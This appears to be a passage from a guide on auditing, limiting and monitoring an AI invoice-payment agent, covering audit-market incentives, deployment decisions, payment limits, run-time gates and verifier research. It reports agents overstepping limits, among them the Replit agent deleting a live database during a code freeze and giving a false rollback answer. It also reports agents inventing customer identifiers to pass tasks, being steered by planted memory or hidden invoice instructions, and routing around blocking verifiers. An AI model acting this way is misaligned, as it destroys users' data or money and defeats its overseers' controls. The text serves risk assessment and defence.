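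Much of the case for stricter rules comes from firms that would profit from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. EY, which sells audits and consulting, published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), on how boards can oversee AI more actively. The firms' commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, and anyone can check Desai's point about the missing definitions by reading the accord. That interest is a better reason to doubt their claims about how much auditing a company needs to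 buy.

Desai also warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford expensive audits, which would leave part of the market unchecked. If an audit costs €25,000 and the invoice buyer pays €10,000 a year for the agent (invented figures), neither the buyer nor the seller is likely to commission one. Ten customers could share the cost, but each would still need to test the agent with its own supplier list and permissions. The American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC now offer to examine a firm's security controls and run technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

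The hope of a job can also lead an assessor to serve the company it assesses, a problem known as capture. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job the next day.

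Academic proposals need the same scrutiny. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their warning about self-review to their own paper, and say that readers should bear in mind any interest its authors have in the market for audits. Partly for this reason, they wrote the scales for others to apply without their help.

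## Decide whether and under what limits to deploy

The assessor now has test results, a list of faults and a grade for the audit, and can recommend one of four decisions. The buyer makes the final choice, because it would bear most of any loss.

| Decision | What the agent may do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing on real systems | The agent breaks a severe requirement, and no outside control can prevent the loss |
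| Restrict | Some functions only, such as drafting payments that a clerk sends | The faults lie in functions that the buyer can remove or check |
| Trial | Real work for a fixed period, under a loss limit | Controls contain the known faults, but the failure bound is too high for full use |
| Deploy | The full workload, with monitoring | The buyer could bear the losses at the failure bound, and has tested how to stop the agent |

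A good average can't make up for breaking a severe requirement. If strangers can get the agent to change a supplier's bank account, it isn't ready to pay anyone, even if it handles 99% of invoices perfectly. The buyer should also treat any untested requirement as unmet.

### The invoice agent's decision record

This record brings the earlier results together, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
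|---|---|
| Version | Harness files on the signed list of 2 November, with the dated model identifier |
| Requirements met in every test | 1 and 3 to 7 |
| Requirements broken | 2, in nine of 100 attacks through altered memory; 8, in 8 of 320 runs that stopped without paying or asking anyone |
| Other open fault | Wrong amount on one Swiss-franc invoice in three of ten runs |
| Failure bound | Wrong payments in at most 0.96% of finished runs, at 95% confidence, without attacks |
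| Evidence grade | 2, because an outside witness holds the daily hashes |
| Not tested | New suppliers |
| Decision | Trial for three months |
| Conditions | Existing suppliers and euro invoices only; memory restored before each invoice; the gateway blocks unlisted accounts; at most €500 per payment and €3,000 a day; a clerk takes over any invoice left unfinished after an hour |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable |
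| Expiry | 28 February, or earlier if the agent or its use changes |

The conditions address the faults and the gap in testing. Restoring the memory removes notes that an attacker planted during earlier invoices, and the gateway refuses any unlisted account, whatever the memory contains. The failure bound wouldn't apply to an agent that kept its memory, because the assessor restored the memory before each test run.

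### Set a payment limit

To set the limit, the buyer first decides how much it could bear to lose in a month, L. If the agent pays n invoices a month and the failure bound is p, the highest safe payment on average is:

limit = L / (n × p)

Suppose the buyer could bear to lose €3,000 a month and gives the agent 300 invoices a month (invented figures). At the upper bound on the error rate, the agent would make 300 × 0.0096 = 2.88 wrong payments a month, so the limit per payment is €3,000 / 2.88, or about €1,040. This assumes that every wrong payment is for the full limit and that the buyer recovers none of it.

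But 2.88 is an average, and at the same failure rate the agent would make more than six wrong payments in about 3% of months. Dividing €3,000 by six gives the €500 limit in the record.

The assessor has to calculate the bound from test runs on the kind of invoice the agent will pay. If only 100 of the 312 finished runs used invoices that meet the trial's conditions, the bound for those invoices is 3.0%, and the assessor needs another 212 clean runs on such invoices to lower it to 0.96%.

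The limit can rise as evidence accumulates. If an accountant checks 900 trial payments and finds no mistakes, the bound falls to 0.33%. At most about 2% of months would then have more than three wrong payments, which would support a limit of €1,000. Before raising the limit, the assessor should test invoices between €500 and €1,000, because the trial won't have included any.

This arithmetic doesn't cover theft, because an attacker who controls the agent would try to misdirect every payment. The limit on total daily payments caps that loss. If someone compares the bank statement with the invoices every evening, a thief can take at most €3,000 before anyone notices, or €15,000 over five working days if the check is weekly.

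### Steps before full use

| Practice | For the invoice agent | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least necessary permissions | It can read mail and request payments, but not delete mail or edit the supplier list | Which permissions the job really needs | Some tasks fail until someone restores a permission |
| Running beside people without effect | It proposes payments while clerks make the real ones | Disagreements on current invoices | Time to settle each disagreement |
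| Small trial | It pays 300 small invoices a month | Bank delays, supplier complaints and other effects of real payments | Up to the tolerable loss, or more in a bad month |
| Approval of irreversible actions | A manager releases every payment above the limit | Mistakes that a person can spot | Delay, and attention that fades |
| Tested stop and rollback | The buyer revokes the bank credential halfway through a batch and restores the ledger | How long stopping takes and what nobody can undo | A few hours for each drill |
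| Named owner | One manager and a deputy may stop the agent | Whether anyone has that authority on a Sunday | Part of two people's time |
| Incident plan | It lists whom to call at the bank, which records to save and when to tell suppliers | Missing contacts and permissions, if staff rehearse it | About half a day |

Running the agent beside the clerks probably gives the most evidence for the money. The buyer receives about 1,180 invoices a month, so model fees of €0.04 per invoice come to about €47 (invented figures). If every proposal is correct, the upper bound on the error rate falls to about 0.25%. An accountant has to settle disagreements, since the clerk may be wrong, and should also check some cases where the clerk and the agent agree. This step can't show what the agent does when the bank loses a confirmation, because the agent isn't sending payments.

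The buyer can also test the approval step by putting a few wrong payments in the manager's queue and counting how many she stops. To stop the agent, the owner should revoke its credentials at the bank, because the agent may not follow a message telling it to stop.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a programming agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's company. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning no one should change the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). Most of the public details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

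The instruction didn't protect the data because it was only text for the model to take into account. The agent could still delete the live database, and evidently no software held the command for Lemkin's approval. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

Separate databases for development and live use would have prevented the loss if the agent could have reached only the development copy. An approval step built into the database could also have stopped the deletion. In a small trial on unimportant data, the deletion would have done little harm. A named owner or a stop button would probably have helped less, since a database can be deleted before anyone reacts.

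If Lemkin had practised a rollback beforehand, he wouldn't have had to rely on the agent's answer about whether it would work. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him it wouldn't, but that he recovered the data. In a post quoted by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked.

Replit responded by separating development and live databases automatically, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The invoice buyer can copy most of this, but restoring a ledger doesn't bring back money that has left the bank, so payments need to be checked before they go out.

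### Checks that block actions at run time

A gate is a program that checks each of the agent's tool calls before it reaches the tool. Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay a supplier €480. The gate looks up the account on the supplier list, the amount on the purchase order and any earlier payment at the bank. It then either passes the call on or refuses it with a reason. It ignores the agent's output about these facts, so a false note of the manager's approval in an invoice doesn't affect the decision.

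In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate that allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, no rule prohibits it, it meets every applicable requirement, and no check ends in an error. If the supplier list failed to load, for example, the gate would block all payments, which is inconvenient but safer than letting them through.

LEANGUARD also records each call before sending it, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action while the result is unknown. This would stop the invoice agent from paying twice after a timeout. Sankar and colleagues proved that the gate applies its rules correctly. The proof helps only if the records are accurate, every call goes through the gate and the rules themselves are right.

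### The verifier tax

An agent blocked from taking a forbidden action may not find a permitted way to finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each combination of two open models and three harnesses ran every task three times, for 2,970 runs in all.

One of the three harnesses carried out every action immediately. The other two added a planner and a verifier, and used the same language model for every role. In one of these, the verifier also had the company's rules. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could try again. After three rejections in a row, the harness carried out the last proposed action anyway.

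For one model on the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94% of forbidden actions. Yet few runs completed the task without breaking a rule, which the researchers call safe success:

| Model and tasks | All successes, no verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with rules | Safe successes, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
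| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier harnesses also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. Many violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the run counted as a success.

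Dantas and colleagues conclude that agents found other unsafe routes when the verifier blocked them. The table doesn't show that blocking caused the low rates of safe success, because they were already close to zero without blocking and never fell when the researchers added the verifier with rules. If a verifier catches 94% of forbidden actions and its misses are independent, an agent that attempts ten forbidden actions has about a 46% chance of getting at least one through.

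Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated the figures. Both models were small, and larger ones may recover better from a refusal.

Other benchmarks agree that finishing a task and staying within the rules are different things, although these results don't measure the effect of blocking:

- The best of 13 agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks safely in a test by Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*.
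- In *AgentS4D* (2026), agents completed the task in 97% of 4,461 unsafe runs.
- The model that best avoided forbidden actions in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ranked only 14th overall.

### Gates that did better

Gates made of ordinary code have had better results than the language-model verifiers in Sah and colleagues' study. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four gates to an airline agent that used GPT-4o mini. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, because the gates blocked some wrong changes that would have made tasks fail. Nearly all the gain came from one gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another was right only 5% of the time, so each gate should be tested separately.

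In tests with five models, the LEANGUARD gate blocked every call its rules forbade. Without it, the agents carried out at least 33 such calls. When the gate gave reasons for its refusals, task success was 70.9%, against 72.7% with no gate, a difference that wasn't significant. But in another benchmark, a gate that allowed agents only to read data cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. How much blocking reduces task success depends heavily on whether the rules leave the agent enough permission to do its job.

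Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn written policies into gate rules. Many first drafts didn't work. One required customers to prove their identity before any action, and so blocked the lookups needed to identify them. After automatic checks had repaired or removed faulty rules, the share of record-changing calls that broke the airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. (All three researchers work for the company that developed the system.)

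In a test with a simulated bank, the gate allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack runs the agent sent the money to another known payee. The gate also refused to pay a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

The invoice buyer's gate should therefore check that each payment goes to the supplier on its purchase order, not just any supplier on the list. Before switching the gate on, the buyer can run it on last year's correct payments to see which it would refuse. After repeated refusals, the gate should keep the payment blocked and alert a person, as the design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) does.

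### When approval expires

The decision covers one version of the agent doing one job. Any of these changes should trigger a retest:

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or settings | The full set of ordinary, rare and hostile cases |
| New instructions, tool or permission | Every requirement the change could affect, forced faults, and attacks that use the change |
| Different memory, or memory kept between invoices | Attacks through memory, and repeated runs from old and new memory |
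| New use, such as another currency or larger payments | A fresh sample of those invoices, with its own failure bound |
| A wrong payment or an unexplained change in behaviour | The original case and variations of it |
| Six months without a retest | The minimum set below |

After any trigger, the assessor should run at least this minimum set:

- 50 ordinary invoices that the vendor has never seen
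- two cases for each requirement
- every fault and successful attack found so far
- a bank timeout and a lost confirmation
- one forbidden call for each rule in the gate
- a stop and rollback drill

This set can show that something has broken, but it is too small to re-establish the failure bound. After a model change, the assessor needs 299 new runs without a failure to support a bound of 1%. At €0.04 a run, the model fees would be about €12, which is too little to justify skipping the runs.

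There is no agreed standard for what should trigger a new evaluation, so the list of triggers is a matter of judgement. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4), which drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, includes this among the questions still open.

The report divides monitoring into six categories, and the invoice buyer can find something to measure in most of them:

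- **Functionality:** wrong payments in a random monthly sample
- **Operations:** timeouts and unfinished invoices
- **Human factors:** how often the manager refuses a payment, and how long she looks at each one
- **Security:** blocked calls and invoices containing hidden instructions
- **Compliance:** missing invoices and late payments

The sixth category, large-scale impacts, matters less for a single company's invoice agent.

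Rao and colleagues also warn that correct answers are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. A supplier may take weeks to complain about a missing payment. The buyer can have an accountant recheck 50 random payments a month. If the accountant found no errors in a year, those 600 payments would put an upper bound of about 0.5% on the agent's error rate, provided the agent hadn't changed during that year.

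### When the vendor refuses access

A buyer can make a reasonable case for using an agent whose vendor won't show how it works. The buyer can still test the agent from outside, check every payment at the bank and require payments to pass through a gate that the buyer controls. If the gate allows at most €3,000 a day, the agent can't spend more than that, whatever its code contains. The vendor may also have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting other customers' data. Turning the agent down doesn't remove all risk, because clerks make wrong payments too. The buyer should measure the clerks' error rate before deciding that the agent's is too high.

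The case against deploying is that the buyer can't tell whether the agent it tested is still the one it uses. The vendor could change the model overnight, and the failure bound would no longer apply. Outside tests are also poor at finding hidden behaviour, and without full traces the buyer may never learn why something went wrong. A payment limit doesn't protect information, so an agent that reads the whole mailbox could still leak prices, contracts or bank details.

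The limits on deployment should depend on what the vendor refuses. If the vendor keeps its source code private but completes the inventory, supplies traces and gives notice of changes, the buyer can reasonably run a trial behind its own gate. If the vendor won't say when the agent changes, the buyer can't know when to retest. The agent should then only draft payments for a clerk to check, and have access only to the invoices it needs. If the vendor also insists on full access to the mailbox or a direct connection to the bank, the buyer should refuse.
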